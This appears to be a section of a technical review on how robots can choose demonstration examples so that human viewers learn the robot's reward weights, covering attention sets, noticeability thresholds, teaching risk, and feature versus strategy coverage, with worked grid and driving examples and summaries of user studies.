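Three features can form eight possible sets, including the empty one, and each additional feature doubles that number. The average also requires the softer rule, because exact inference leaves the recharge-tracker with no belief to include.

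If people keep the same attention set throughout a lesson, the teacher has to work through all the examples separately for each set and then average the results. Averaging the likelihoods after every example would describe a person who picks a new set each time. The final average describes the teacher's uncertainty, not any viewer's state of mind. If half the viewers have full attention and half are mud-trackers, exact inference from E and F gives an average belief of 50% on m = 1 and 50% on m = 3, even though each viewer is certain of one value.

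It would also be a mistake to favor the sets that best explain the robot's behavior. That is right when the person with limited attention is the one acting. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan as if some objects on the road were not there. A driver who overlooks ice will drive onto it, so the route is evidence about what the driver noticed. To estimate each driver's biases, Banerjee and colleagues add up the probability of the route over every set of objects the driver might have had in mind. They tested this only on simulated drivers.

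A robot's route contains no such evidence about the person watching it. Suppose a third of the viewers have full attention, a third are mud-trackers and a third are recharge-trackers. Reweighting the sets by how well they explain E and F, with β = 1, would cut the recharge-trackers' estimated share of the audience from 33% to about 3%. They would still make up a third of the actual audience, and the robot makes the least sense to them. P(S) should therefore change only in response to people's own answers.

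Researchers outside robotics have fitted mixtures of this kind to people's choices. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, asked 1,432 Australians to choose between pairs of hypothetical health states described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain. Their model covers all 32 possible attention sets. An ignored attribute gets a weight of zero, and everyone who attends to an attribute gives it the same weight. When all five attributes differed between the two states, they estimated that only 22–28% of people attended to all of them.

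That estimate may be too low. Because the model does not allow tastes to vary, someone who cares only a little about pain can be misclassified as ignoring it. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) discusses studies that allow for both possibilities. Those studies found much lower rates of ignoring, and traced many of the earlier high rates to restrictive models. In the paper's own model, fitted to a different set of choices, waiting time was the only feature people ignored, and about 23% of people ignored it. Teachers who estimate P(S) from test answers face the same problem, because an observer who underestimates a feature's weight can look like one who ignores the feature.

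### Fixed sets, limited sets and graded weights

The mud-tracker and the recharge-tracker each have a set of features that stays the same for every example. This is a reasonable model of someone who consistently misses a feature that is hard to see, such as the length of the route.

Alternatively, people may be limited to k features at a time but able to change which ones. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) applies this idea with k = 1 to a robot that learns when people push its arm. The robot treats each push as a correction to a single feature, infers the most likely one, and updates only that weight. The next push can correct a different feature. Setting k = 1 is too strict for people watching a robot. As Lee and colleagues point out, a teacher has to show at least two features relative to each other, because a robot's behavior reveals only the proportions of its weights.

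Suppose k = 2 and a person tracks the two features in which the routes differ most, measured by the number of mud patches, recharges and steps. This person tracks mud and steps in A and B, and recharging and steps in C and D, so they learn the truth from these four examples. In E and F, they track mud and steps and make the same mistake as the mud-tracker. They never track more features than the mud-tracker does, but they can make sense of C. However, the rule for choosing features is arbitrary. A single trip to a charging station may well be more noticeable than two extra steps.

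The health survey contains some evidence that attention sets depend on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the survey. In some versions, two of the five attributes were always the same for both health states, and the estimated share of people who attended to everything rose to between 28% and 54%, depending on how the researchers constructed the pairs. This should not happen if each person has a fixed set. However, under three of the four construction methods, the share who seemed to ignore everything also rose, so the simpler comparisons did not help everyone.

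Graded attention weights allow a feature to count partly. Each feature gets an attention weight aᵢ from 0 to 1, and the observer uses

advantage(w, a) = sum of aᵢ × wᵢ × Δφᵢ over all features

An attention set is the special case in which every aᵢ is 0 or 1. Returning to E and F with exact inference, suppose the observer gives full attention to mud and steps but only partial attention to recharging:

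| Attention to recharging | Candidates left after E and F |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | m = 3, r = 3.5 |
| 0.65 | m = 3, r = 3.5 or 5.5 |
| 0.5 | m = 3, r = 5.5 |
| 0.2 | None |
| 0 | m = 1, any r |

The observer at 0.5 learns the right penalty for mud but overestimates the value of a recharge. Only the product aᵢ × wᵢ affects how well a candidate fits, so an observer who unknowingly halves the importance of recharging needs a higher r to explain the same route. The fixed-set model cannot produce this error. At 0.2, even the highest r is too low to compensate.

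Graded models also differ in whether features compete for attention. In *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting*, the attention weights of two features add up to 1, as they do in the generalized context model. Merker, Walker and Bobu use separate β values, which need not add up to a fixed total. If features compete, a person may lose track of one feature when a teacher points out another that they had neglected.

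Graded weights are probably more realistic, but a teacher would struggle to estimate them for each person from a handful of test answers. A short list of plausible feature sets is easier to work with.

### How much an ignored feature can cost

Haug and colleagues propose a measure of how much damage ignored features can do, which they call the teaching risk. A matrix A describes what the learner sees. In the case of an attention set, it deletes every feature outside the set from the list of feature amounts. The teaching risk is

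ρ = the maximum of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Here w* is the list of true weights, scaled to length 1. Each v is a change in the feature amounts that the learner cannot see, so ρ is the most reward that an invisible change of length 1 can gain or lose.

When the learner simply drops some features, only changes in those features are invisible, and w*·v reduces to the sum of w*ᵢ × vᵢ over the dropped features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum cannot exceed the length of w* on those features multiplied by the length of v. It reaches that limit when v points in the same direction as the dropped weights. Therefore

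ρ = √(sum of (w*ᵢ)² over the dropped features)

The delivery robot's weights, −3, 3.5 and −1, become −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21 after scaling.

| Ignored features | Teaching risk |
| --- | --- |
| Steps | 0.21 |
| Mud | 0.64 |
| Recharging | 0.74 |
| Mud and recharging | 0.98 |

The risk leads to a performance bound. If the learner's behavior matches the teacher's on every feature that the learner sees, then

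difference in true reward ≤ ρ × distance between their average feature totals

Suppose a mud-tracker predicts a route with the right amount of mud and the right number of steps but leaves out one recharge. The distance is 1, so the bound is 0.74, or 3.5 steps before scaling, and the predicted route is worse by exactly that amount. If the learner matches the tracked features only to within ε, the bound for an attention set becomes ε + ρ × D, where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two ways of behaving.

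A corridor of five cells shows what can go wrong when ρ is large. The reward rises from left to right, but the learner can tell only whether the robot is in the middle cell. The best behavior is to go to the right-hand end and stay near it, but the learner can't distinguish this from going to the left-hand end, which is the worst behavior. Haug and colleagues show that a teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating something less than optimal, such as staying near the middle, but a robot meant to show people its real behavior does not have that option.

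Their theory also predicts the recharge-tracker's problem with F. If the risk is above zero, the best behavior looks suboptimal under every reward the learner could consider. The proof assumes that the achievable feature totals form a region with a smooth boundary. A few routes on a grid don't form such a region, so the mud-tracker can find a reward that explains E and F, though the wrong one.

The teaching risk does not depend on the examples, so it is of limited use for choosing them. A mud-tracker has a risk of 0.74 after either E and F or A and B. The risk also depends on the features' units. If the robot's designers counted steps in tens, the weight on that feature would be −10, and the risk of ignoring it would rise from 0.21 to 0.91. The bound remains valid because the distances change too, but ranking features by risk means little unless their units are comparable. In simulations,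 Haug and colleagues found that learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly high, and they describe the bound as overly conservative.

### Which elements people keep in mind

The teaching risk starts from a given attention set. Value-guided construal is a theory of how people come to have one. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people simplify a problem before planning, and that they balance how useful the simplified version is against how much they have to keep in mind. They call the simplified version a construal. Its value is

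value(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of elements in c

U measures how well the plan works in the real problem, including the parts that c leaves out. The theory assigns each construal a probability proportional to exp(value(c)/α), where a smaller α means more consistent choices. The chance that a person keeps an element in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all construals that contain it. A teacher could use the same calculation to set P(S).

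Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven movable obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each one. The theory predicted these ratings. It also predicted what people remembered in mazes where the best route depended on an obstacle far from it, so people were not just remembering whatever they had passed. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at.

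These elements were obstacles, not reward features. The participants knew the goal, which was to reach the end in as few steps as possible, whereas someone watching a robot is trying to work out its goal. Applying the theory to reward features therefore goes beyond the evidence.

Value-guided construal also gives an odd result for the constructed examples. Suppose someone who knows the robot's true weights has to choose between the two routes in E, and that keeping a feature in mind carries the same penalty as taking one step, as each obstacle does in the maze model. The wrong route is worse by 1.5, so guessing loses 0.75 on average. Counting steps would identify the right route, but carries a penalty of 1. The theory therefore predicts that this person will guess, and the same is true of the other five examples. The examples are informative because the two routes are nearly equal, which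 also means that a wrong choice loses little. People who want to learn the robot's objective have another reason to pay attention, which the theory leaves out.

The main challenge to the theory comes from *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026). A person would have to make a plan with a construal and check that plan against the full problem to find the construal's value. Doing this for every construal would take more effort than keeping everything in mind. In their alternative, people start imagining a route, look just ahead of it, and add an obstacle to their mental model only when the route runs into it.

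Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the maze experiments. Their just-in-time model predicted which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse better than value-guided construal did, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in another. The two models predicted memory of the mazes almost equally well. To distinguish the two models, the researchers then designed a task in which people predicted where a falling ball would land. Some objects were certain to be hit but made no difference to the outcome, while others mattered a great deal but were hit only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted (correlation 0.84). Value-guided construal predicted the opposite (correlation −0.65).

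If people watch robots in the same way, their attention set depends on the route they imagine. Someone who imagines the straight route in A notices the mud because that route crosses it. In D, the robot does not visit a station four steps away, and a viewer who also imagines going straight may never notice the station.

Attention also depends on where things are on the map. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more aware of an obstacle when they were also aware of its neighbors, whether or not it was relevant. A version of value-guided construal that spreads attention to nearby obstacles fitted people's reports better in all three datasets. People who concentrated on one side of the screen in some mazes also tended to do so in others, even when it did not help. These stable differences between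 people are a reason to use a mixture of attention sets instead of one set for everybody. But these models predict attention to objects on the map, so they cannot predict whether a viewer will count the steps.

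## Counting only examples in which a feature visibly changes

Example C, in which the robot walks two extra steps to recharge, looks like wasted effort to a person who tracks only mud. Under exact inference, the example rules out every candidate value, including the one the person correctly learned from A and B. A real viewer would more likely ignore it.

The visible-change rule builds this reaction into the observer model. An example informs the observer about feature j only if

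|Δφⱼ| ≥ τⱼ

As before, Δφⱼ is the amount of the feature on the path shown minus the amount on the comparison path. The threshold τⱼ is the smallest difference in that feature that the observer notices. A smaller difference counts as zero in the observer's sum. If no tracked feature with an unknown weight reaches its threshold, the observer skips the example and keeps their earlier beliefs.

With every threshold set to 1, the mud-tracker skips C and D, and the recharge-tracker skips A and B. Both can now watch all four examples and learn the right value for the feature they track. The rule is a modelling assumption, and none of the robot-teaching studies discussed so far tested it on people.

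The softer version of Bayes' rule has less need for the visible-change rule. With β = 1, the robot's choice in C has a probability of 12% under every value of m, so the mud-tracker's beliefs about mud stay the same, as they would if C were skipped. This holds only because the observer already knows the penalty for a step. An observer who thought that penalty was equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 would put 69% on 0.5 after C, because wasted steps suggest a low penalty. The visible-change rule doesn't prevent this mistake, since the number of steps does change. A stricter version would require at least two tracked features to change, so that the observer could weigh one against the other.

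### Visible changes with a hidden cause

The rule does not stop E from misleading the mud-tracker. Mud and steps both visibly change in E, but the mud-tracker does not notice the recharge that led to the robot's choice.

Robots that learn from people have the same problem. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. If someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it may register only that it is now closer to the table and learn to stay there. A threshold would not have solved this, because when 12 people pushed the arm, even corrections aimed at a feature the robot lacked caused sizeable changes in the features it had. The researchers' method instead checks whether a much gentler push would have changed the known features by the same amount.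 If so, the person probably meant something else, and the robot learns little from the push.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to demonstrations. When an input is improbable under every candidate objective, the robot loses confidence in its whole set of candidates. A person watching a robot might similarly skip any example that even their best candidate explains badly. The table compares this approach with the visible-change rule, using β = 1 and an arbitrary cut-off of 50%.

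| Example and observer | Probability of the robot's choice under the best candidate | Visible-change rule | Cut-off at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, tracks mud and steps | 12% | Skips it | Skips it |
| F, tracks recharging and steps | 3% | Counts it | Skips it |
| E, tracks mud and steps | 88% | Counts it | Counts it |

The cut-off handles F better, but neither rule catches E, because the wrong explanation fits it well. Bobu and colleagues say their method has the same weakness and that only more input can reveal the error. Adding A would be enough for the mud-tracker, since no candidate fits both A and E.

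Lee and colleagues' 2024 model instead resets the viewer's modelled beliefs when new information conflicts heavily with them. If C triggered a reset, a viewer who tracks mud would lose what they had correctly learned from A and B, whereas skipping C preserves it.

### The route the viewer expected

In A to F, the robot has only two routes, so the comparison path is the other one. Most maps have many routes, and a feature may change when compared with one route but not another.

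Suppose a wall has two gaps. The nearer gap contains a mud patch, and the farther gap is clean but takes six extra steps to use. The robot drives through the mud, because one patch is only as bad as three steps. A viewer who expected the detour sees one more mud patch and six fewer steps than they expected, and learns that a patch is at most as bad as six steps (m ≤ 6).

The standard method, which changes one action and then continues as well as possible, never produces that detour. If the robot takes a step toward the clean gap, its best continuation is to turn back and cross the mud, since two wasted steps and one patch are better than six extra steps. The comparison path then has as much mud as the path shown, so under the visible-change rule the example teaches nothing about mud. Changing one action alters the amount of mud only if the robot backs out of the patch and drives in again,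 which few viewers would consider.

In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues describe both errors. The standard method can undervalue an example by leaving out the route a person expects, or overvalue it by including routes that never occur to them. Their alternative compares whole routes:

w·(φ(path shown) − φ(best path under the weights the viewer believes)) ≥ 0

Whether an example passes the visible-change rule now depends on what the viewer already believes:

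| Viewer's belief | Expected route in A | Does A count? | Expected route in B | Does B count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1 | Through the mud | Yes | Through the mud | No |
| m = 3 | Around it | No | Through the mud | No |
| m = 5 | Around it | No | Around it | Yes |

If someone believes that m = 5, they learn nothing from A, because the robot does exactly what they expected. Treating A as uninformative is reasonable for a person with one firm belief, but too strict for someone who is unsure, since a correct guess should make them more confident. Lee and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by sampling several possible beliefs, and their 2024 model picks beliefs that are far apart.

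Viewers may also be wrong about which routes were open to the robot. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated this mistake with the roles reversed. Their robot inferred a person's reward from the person's choice, but had the wrong list of the person's options. The robot tended to be overconfident when its list was too short and underconfident when it was too long. Most of these errors were harmless, with a median loss of zero for every type of mistake. The worst errors occurred when the robot's list included an excellent option that the person did not have, and in the extreme case the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

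A viewer who overlooks a wall could make this kind of error. If the wall blocks a clean shortcut, a robot that goes through the mud instead will seem to the viewer to like mud.

### Changes from one map to the next

The visible-change rule compares two routes on the same map, and the viewer usually has to imagine one of them. A teacher can make this easier by choosing the order of the maps. Suppose the first map is clean and the second is identical except for one mud patch. The viewer sees the robot go straight in the first video and around the mud in the second, so the first video shows the route the viewer would otherwise have to imagine. But a change to the map may not change the route, as when the new mud patch is far from the robot's path.

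The best evidence on changes between maps comes from *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), which reports two online experiments with three grid tasks. The robot had to deliver a package past mud, choose between two goals with different rewards, or decide whether to fetch a skateboard that reduced the penalty for later steps. Plain shapes and colors stood in for the objects so people could not guess the rewards from everyday knowledge. After each lesson, participants predicted the robot's path on two easy, two medium and two hard maps. The researchers called a map hard if few settings of the weights would lead to the right path.

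In the first experiment, examples that were more informative for an ideal learner did not help people more. The researchers suspect that two or three examples per task were too few, since people sometimes benefit from repetition. They also question their measure of informativeness because it relied on one-action comparison paths.

In the second experiment, 108 other participants received five examples per task. For half of them, the algorithm favored uncluttered maps that closely resembled the previous one, so that a single new mud patch might explain why the robot changed its route. For the other half, it favored cluttered maps that differed as much as possible from the previous one. On hard tests, the first group scored 45% and the second 31% (p < 0.001). The groups did not differ significantly on easy or medium tests, or overall (p = 0.13).

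The same experiment varied the order of the examples. Going from easy to hard worked no better than going from hard to easy. Participants who saw only highly informative examples did better on hard tests than those who went from easy to hard (46% against 34%), but no better overall. The researchers note that many of their examples gave information about several weights at once, which may have been difficult to process in any order.

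Surprisingly, people who saw the uncluttered, similar maps rated them as more puzzling and more effortful. The researchers partly blame the wording of the questions, but a comment from one participant, who thought they had seen the same distance to the goal twice with different outcomes, suggests another reason. Participants could not rewatch earlier examples, and some mistook two similar maps for the same one. The change between maps was too small for them to notice or remember, so the robot's behavior seemed inconsistent. Changes between maps may therefore also need a threshold.

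The hard-test result supports the idea that people learn subtle trade-offs better when little else changes. It does not test the visible-change rule, because the researchers did not control how much each feature differed between the path shown and the comparison path. They also varied clutter and similarity together, so either could be responsible for the result.

A direct test would keep the information the same and vary only the size of the difference. One group could see the robot take two extra steps to avoid one mud patch, and another could see it take six extra steps to avoid three. Both examples imply m ≥ 2. If the rule is right and some people in the first group miss the smaller difference, the second group should predict the robot's behavior around mud more accurately.

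### Noticeable features and important ones

Recharging has the largest weight of the robot's three features, but the station may be a small icon at the edge of the map. The size of a weight measures how important a feature is to the robot, while the threshold depends on how easily a viewer sees the feature.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these in a model of people who compare two options, such as two chatbot answers. The logarithm of the odds that a person picks the first option is

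η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better the first option really is, and β is how much attention the person pays to what makes it better. η covers influences unrelated to value, such as an eye-catching format. When η is zero, people split evenly either because the options are close (Δ near zero) or because the difference is hard to see (β near zero). We cannot tell which from their choices, because the choices depend only on the product of β and Δ. A robot teacher has the same difficulty when a viewer fails to predict a trip to the charging station.

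It also matters whether the threshold applies to each feature or to the total reward. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a model that Luce introduced in 1956, in which a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ

The function u gives the total value of an option, and δ is the just noticeable difference. In examples A to F, the robot's route is better than the alternative by only 0.5 to 1.5. Someone with δ = 2 would consider all six pairs of routes equally good, even though every pair differs by at least two steps and by a mud patch or a recharge. The robot's choice already shows viewers which route is better, so they only have to see how the routes differ. Separate thresholds for each feature therefore fit this task better than a single threshold on total value.

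The distinction affects which examples a teacher should choose, because the most informative comparisons are often between options of nearly equal value. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* (Cantillo, Amaya and Ortúzar, 2010) notes that survey designers deliberately offer options that people find about equally attractive, so thresholds for noticing differences can be a problem. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether someone would rather it moved at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The person can't tell the two speeds apart, even though either answer would in theory rule out half of the possible speeds. The mud examples avoid this problem because their routes are close in total reward but clearly different in mud and steps, so a teacher should look for more examples like them.

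### Setting the threshold

Robotics researchers have mostly chosen thresholds by assumption, without measuring what people notice. For example, Bıyık and colleagues set theirs to 1 unit of reward in simulations. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses 0.01 for simulated people, on features with a maximum size of 1. This was the coarsest of the three values tested, and was chosen as the most realistic.

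Transport researchers have tried to estimate thresholds from people's choices. *A Discrete Choice Model Incorporating Thresholds for Perception in Attribute Values* lets thresholds vary at random and differ between people. Cantillo and Ortuzar, in *Implications of thresholds in discrete choice modelling*, conclude that a model that ignores real thresholds gives biased estimates and may predict badly. *Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings* (2014) uses artificial data to show that detecting even a sharp threshold takes many observations. A teacher with only a handful of test answers from each viewer is therefore unlikely to detect one.

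Asking people directly would be easier. In their user study, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants whether they could tell the two options apart. Before a lesson, a robot teacher could show people pairs of routes and ask which has more mud and which is longer. The threshold for each feature would be the smallest difference that most people identify correctly. The threshold for steps may need to increase with the route's length, because two extra steps are easier to notice on a route of six than on a route of forty.

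The threshold for steps strongly affects what people learn from A to D. Suppose a viewer tracks all three features and notices a difference of one mud patch or one recharge, but may need a larger difference in steps:

| Smallest step difference noticed | A | B | C | D | Candidates left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | m ≥ 2 | m ≤ 4 | r ≥ 2 | r ≤ 4 | m = 3, r = 3.5 |
| 3 | Nothing | m ≤ 4 | Nothing | r ≤ 4 | m = 1 or 3, r = 1.5 or 3.5 |
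| 5 | Nothing | No value fits | Nothing | No value fits | None |

In the second row, the detour in A seems to take no extra steps, so any penalty for mud explains it. In the third row, the robot in B seems to drive through mud for no reason. The visible-change rule still counts B, because the amount of mud changes.

If the teacher sets the threshold too low, it will overestimate what people have learned. It would end the lesson after D, although the viewer in the second row still has four candidates left. Too high a threshold will make it reject useful examples. With a threshold of three steps, it would never show a detour around a single mud patch, because the robot never takes more than two extra steps to avoid one on this grid.

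Larger examples can avoid this limitation. A four-step detour around two patches implies m ≥ 2, just as A does, but doubles both differences. However, viewers have more to count, and the 2021 results favor uncluttered maps. A teacher who is unsure of the threshold should still probably set it somewhat high. Viewers can learn the right limit from an example with an unnecessarily large difference, but if they miss a small difference, they may learn nothing or draw the wrong conclusion.

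## Choosing examples that cover features and behaviors

A teacher who knew a viewer's attention set and thresholds could calculate the best examples for that viewer, but in practice the teacher has to guess both. A more cautious method is to list what every lesson must contain and add examples until they cover the list. The items can be reward features or kinds of behavior, and the two lists lead to different lessons.

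### Two limits for every weight

Feature coverage means choosing examples so that each reward feature is informative at least once. A single example limits a weight on one side only, as the first mud detour did, so a thorough version asks for two limits:

1. Choose one feature as the unit of measurement, because behavior reveals only the proportions of the weights. Steps suit the delivery robot, since most people already expect a robot not to waste them.
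2. For every other feature, collect the maps on which the path shown and the comparison path differ in that feature and in the unit, but in nothing else. Under the visible-change rule, drop any map where the viewer would miss either difference.
3. Pick a map on which the robot gives up some of the unit to get a better amount of the feature. This sets a lower limit on the size of the weight.
4. Pick another on which the robot refuses to do so. This sets an upper limit.
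5. If the range between the limits is too wide to predict the robot on the maps that matter, swap in examples whose two routes are closer in total reward.

Examples A to D meet these requirements because A and B limit the penalty for mud, and C and D limit the value of a recharge. A robot with n features needs 2(n − 1) such examples, so the delivery robot needs four and a robot with five features needs eight. The procedure is an illustration, and none of the robot-teaching studies discussed so far tried it on people.

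Feature coverage resembles the method of Brown and Niekum, whose list contains inequalities instead of features. One inequality can involve several features, so feature coverage is stricter. Examples E and F single out the true weights among the nine candidates, but if the weights could take any value, E and F would limit neither weight. For instance, a mud penalty of 6.5 and a recharge worth 10 would fit both examples.

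The second step is often difficult outside a grid. A car can't change lanes without turning, and it usually changes its speed and its distance from other cars at the same time. The teacher may have to settle for the maps on which the fewest other features change.

### One example of every behavior

Strategy coverage means choosing examples so that the viewer sees each distinct kind of behavior at least once:

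1. Group the environments by the kind of choice the robot faces, such as merging into a lane where another car is driving.
2. Within each group, sort the robot's possible paths into strategies, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it.
3. Compute the robot's best path in every environment and note which strategy it belongs to. Leave out any strategy the robot never uses.
4. For each remaining strategy, show one environment in which the robot uses it, preferably the one that is most informative under the observer model.

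The result depends on how the teacher divides paths into strategies. In *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang (2019) divided them by hand for a driving task but suggested that an algorithm could cluster paths with similar feature amounts. Another option is to count two paths as the same strategy if one can be bent into the other without passing through an obstacle.

With this procedure, the teacher doesn't need to know which features a viewer tracks. Someone who never thinks about the gap between two cars can still see that the robot sometimes merges behind. However, seeing both behaviors isn't enough to predict when the robot will switch between them.

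### Merging with one kind of coverage

A made-up driving example shows how the two procedures differ. Suppose a self-driving car's reward has only two features. The reward drops by 1 for each second of delay and by c for each meter that the gap to another car falls short of a safe distance. The true value of c is 0.5, but the viewer knows only that c is positive.

| Example | What the car does | The alternative | What it implies |
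| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | Merges ahead with a safe gap | Merge behind with a safe gap, 6 seconds later | Nothing about c |
| H | Merges behind with a safe gap | Merge ahead 4 seconds later, 10 meters short of a safe gap | Nothing about c |
| J | Waits 3 seconds for a safe gap, then merges ahead | Merge ahead at once, 8 meters short | c ≥ 0.375 |
| K | Merges ahead at once, 6 meters short | Wait 4 seconds for a safe gap, then merge ahead | c ≤ 0.67 |
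| L | Merges behind with a safe gap, 3 seconds later | Merge ahead at once, 8 meters short | c ≥ 0.375 |

G and H achieve strategy coverage because they show the viewer one merge of each kind. They do not achieve feature coverage, because the car's choice in each is at least as good as any alternative on both features and would be the same for any positive c. J and K together give c an upper and a lower bound, but the car merges ahead in both, so they do not achieve strategy coverage.

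Suppose the car can either merge ahead at once, 12 meters short of a safe gap, or merge behind safely 4 seconds later. It will merge behind, because 12 × 0.5 is more than 4. An ideal learner who has seen J and K will predict this, since every value of c that is still possible leads to the same choice. An ideal learner who has seen G and H instead will be unsure. But a person who has seen J and K may remember mainly that this car merges ahead, and predict that it will do so again.

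K and L cover both features and behaviors with two examples. The two behaviors lie on opposite sides of the same trade-off, so one gives the upper limit on c and the other the lower limit. A to D also cover both, since the delivery robot goes both around and through mud, and both accepts and declines a trip to the station. When a robot has many features, though, a single pair of behaviors cannot limit every weight.

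### A highway with 21,216 variations

The 2017 study by Huang and colleagues tested strategy coverage on people. Their simulated highway has three lanes and one other car. The self-driving car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed and aims either to merge right or to drive forward. The other car starts at one of 16 distances, in one of three lanes and at one of 13 speeds. It then either keeps its speed or changes it in one of 16 ways, which makes 17 possibilities. Combining these options gives 2 × 16 × 3 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 environments.

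The researchers divided them into four situations with two behaviors each. Huang gives the number of environments in each situation:

| Situation | Environments | The two behaviors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging right, with the other car in the right lane | 3,536 | Merge ahead, or merge behind |
| Driving forward, with the other car in front | 1,768 | Stay behind, or change lanes to pass |
| Driving forward, with the other car close behind | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
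| No interaction with the other car | 14,144 | Merge freely, or drive forward freely |

Two thirds of the environments are in the last row, where the car would drive in much the same way whatever its trade-offs were.

The car's reward weights five features: closeness to the other car (−64), acceleration (−0.1), deviation from its starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1), and distance from its goal (−0.5). The first weight is not directly comparable with the others because the researchers scaled only the other four features to run from 0 to 1. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about other cars.

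After watching the examples, participants took six tests, one for each behavior in the first three situations. In each test, they saw four possible paths, two for each behavior, and chose the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored its negative. Someone who guessed at random and always gave a confidence of 4 would average −2.

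### Five ways to be inexact

The researchers wanted to know which observer model would choose the best examples. In each of their models, the viewer imagines the best path under a candidate set of weights and compares it with the path the car took. Let d be the distance between the two paths. The models differ in what a large distance does to the candidate:

All-or-nothing: P(path | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

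Graded: P(path | w) ∝ exp(−λ × d)

The threshold τ is the largest distance the viewer tolerates, and λ controls how quickly a candidate loses credibility. Each version can measure distance in three ways:

| Distance | How it works | The viewer it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Difference in total reward under w | Cannot tell apart paths that are almost equally good |
| Physical | Average distance between the car's positions at each moment | Cannot tell apart paths that look alike |
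| Strategy | Zero for the same behavior, infinite otherwise | Notices only which behavior the car chose |

Combining two effects with three distances gives six models, but only five are distinct. The all-or-nothing and graded rules are identical with the strategy distance, because a candidate either matches the behavior or has zero probability. Exact inference is the all-or-nothing reward model with τ = 0.

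Comparing paths by reward can give a different result from comparing them by physical distance. Suppose merging ahead and merging behind are almost equally good under some candidate reward function, but its best path merges behind. If the car merges ahead, a viewer who judges by reward will keep the candidate, while one who judges by appearance will reject it because the two paths are many meters apart.

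Huang and colleagues chose τ and λ by trying powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000, not by fitting them to people's answers. They kept the value that made the algorithm select the most distinct examples, provided that the probability of the true weights rose by at least 0.1 after the first example. When Huang later simulated viewers who were only twice as reluctant to reject candidates as the chosen values implied, the viewers learned almost nothing from any of the lessons.

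For each model, the algorithm greedily chose a lesson of up to ten environments. In simulations, each lesson worked best for learners that followed the model used to produce it. Lessons based on physical distance also worked fairly well for learners that followed other models. An exact learner learned the true weights from any lesson, even a random one, but real people are unlikely to learn so easily.

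### What 161 viewers learned

The first experiment compared the five models and exact inference. Of 191 people recruited online, 161 passed an attention check. The lessons based on physical distance led to the best scores and those based on reward distance to the worst, although the overall effect of distance was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Scores did not differ reliably between all-or-nothing and graded models.

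The best single model combined physical distance with all-or-nothing elimination. People taught with its examples scored significantly higher than those taught with exact inference (p = 0.025). The researchers suggest that people judge by what looks similar, and that they may find it easier to track what is still possible than a full set of probabilities.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers picked the best of the five models after seeing all their scores, and a simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.125. The exact-inference group also saw only one example, and so only one of the eight behaviors. The better model may have helped mainly because its examples covered more of the behaviors.

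More examples did not help in themselves. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.03).

A follow-up compared the best model's examples with ones that a person might happen to encounter. The researchers recruited 33 more people, of whom 28 passed the check, and showed them eight randomly chosen environments. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact-inference model's examples appeared to do worse than the random ones.

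The researchers generated 1,000 random lessons, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact learner, and used the middle one to avoid an unusually good or bad lesson. But that lesson taught an exact learner perfectly, so at least half of the 1,000 must have tied for first. The researchers therefore could not tell from the ranking whether the lesson was typical for people, which weakens every comparison with the random group.

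### When one behavior is worse than none

The researchers then looked at which tests people got wrong. People usually did well on tests of a behavior if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite behavior in that situation, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge ahead, but never behind, tended to expect it to merge ahead every time.

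To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each behavior, meaning those that showed the behavior. If there were none, the count was minus the number of examples that showed the opposite behavior.

| Merges ahead shown | Merges behind shown | Helpful for the test on merging ahead | Helpful for the test on merging behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
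| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between this count and people's scores was 0.83. That is very high for a study of this kind, partly because it was calculated from each group's average score on each test, and averaging out individual differences usually makes correlations stronger. The researchers also devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same scores, so the correlation describes these results well but does not test the idea on new people.

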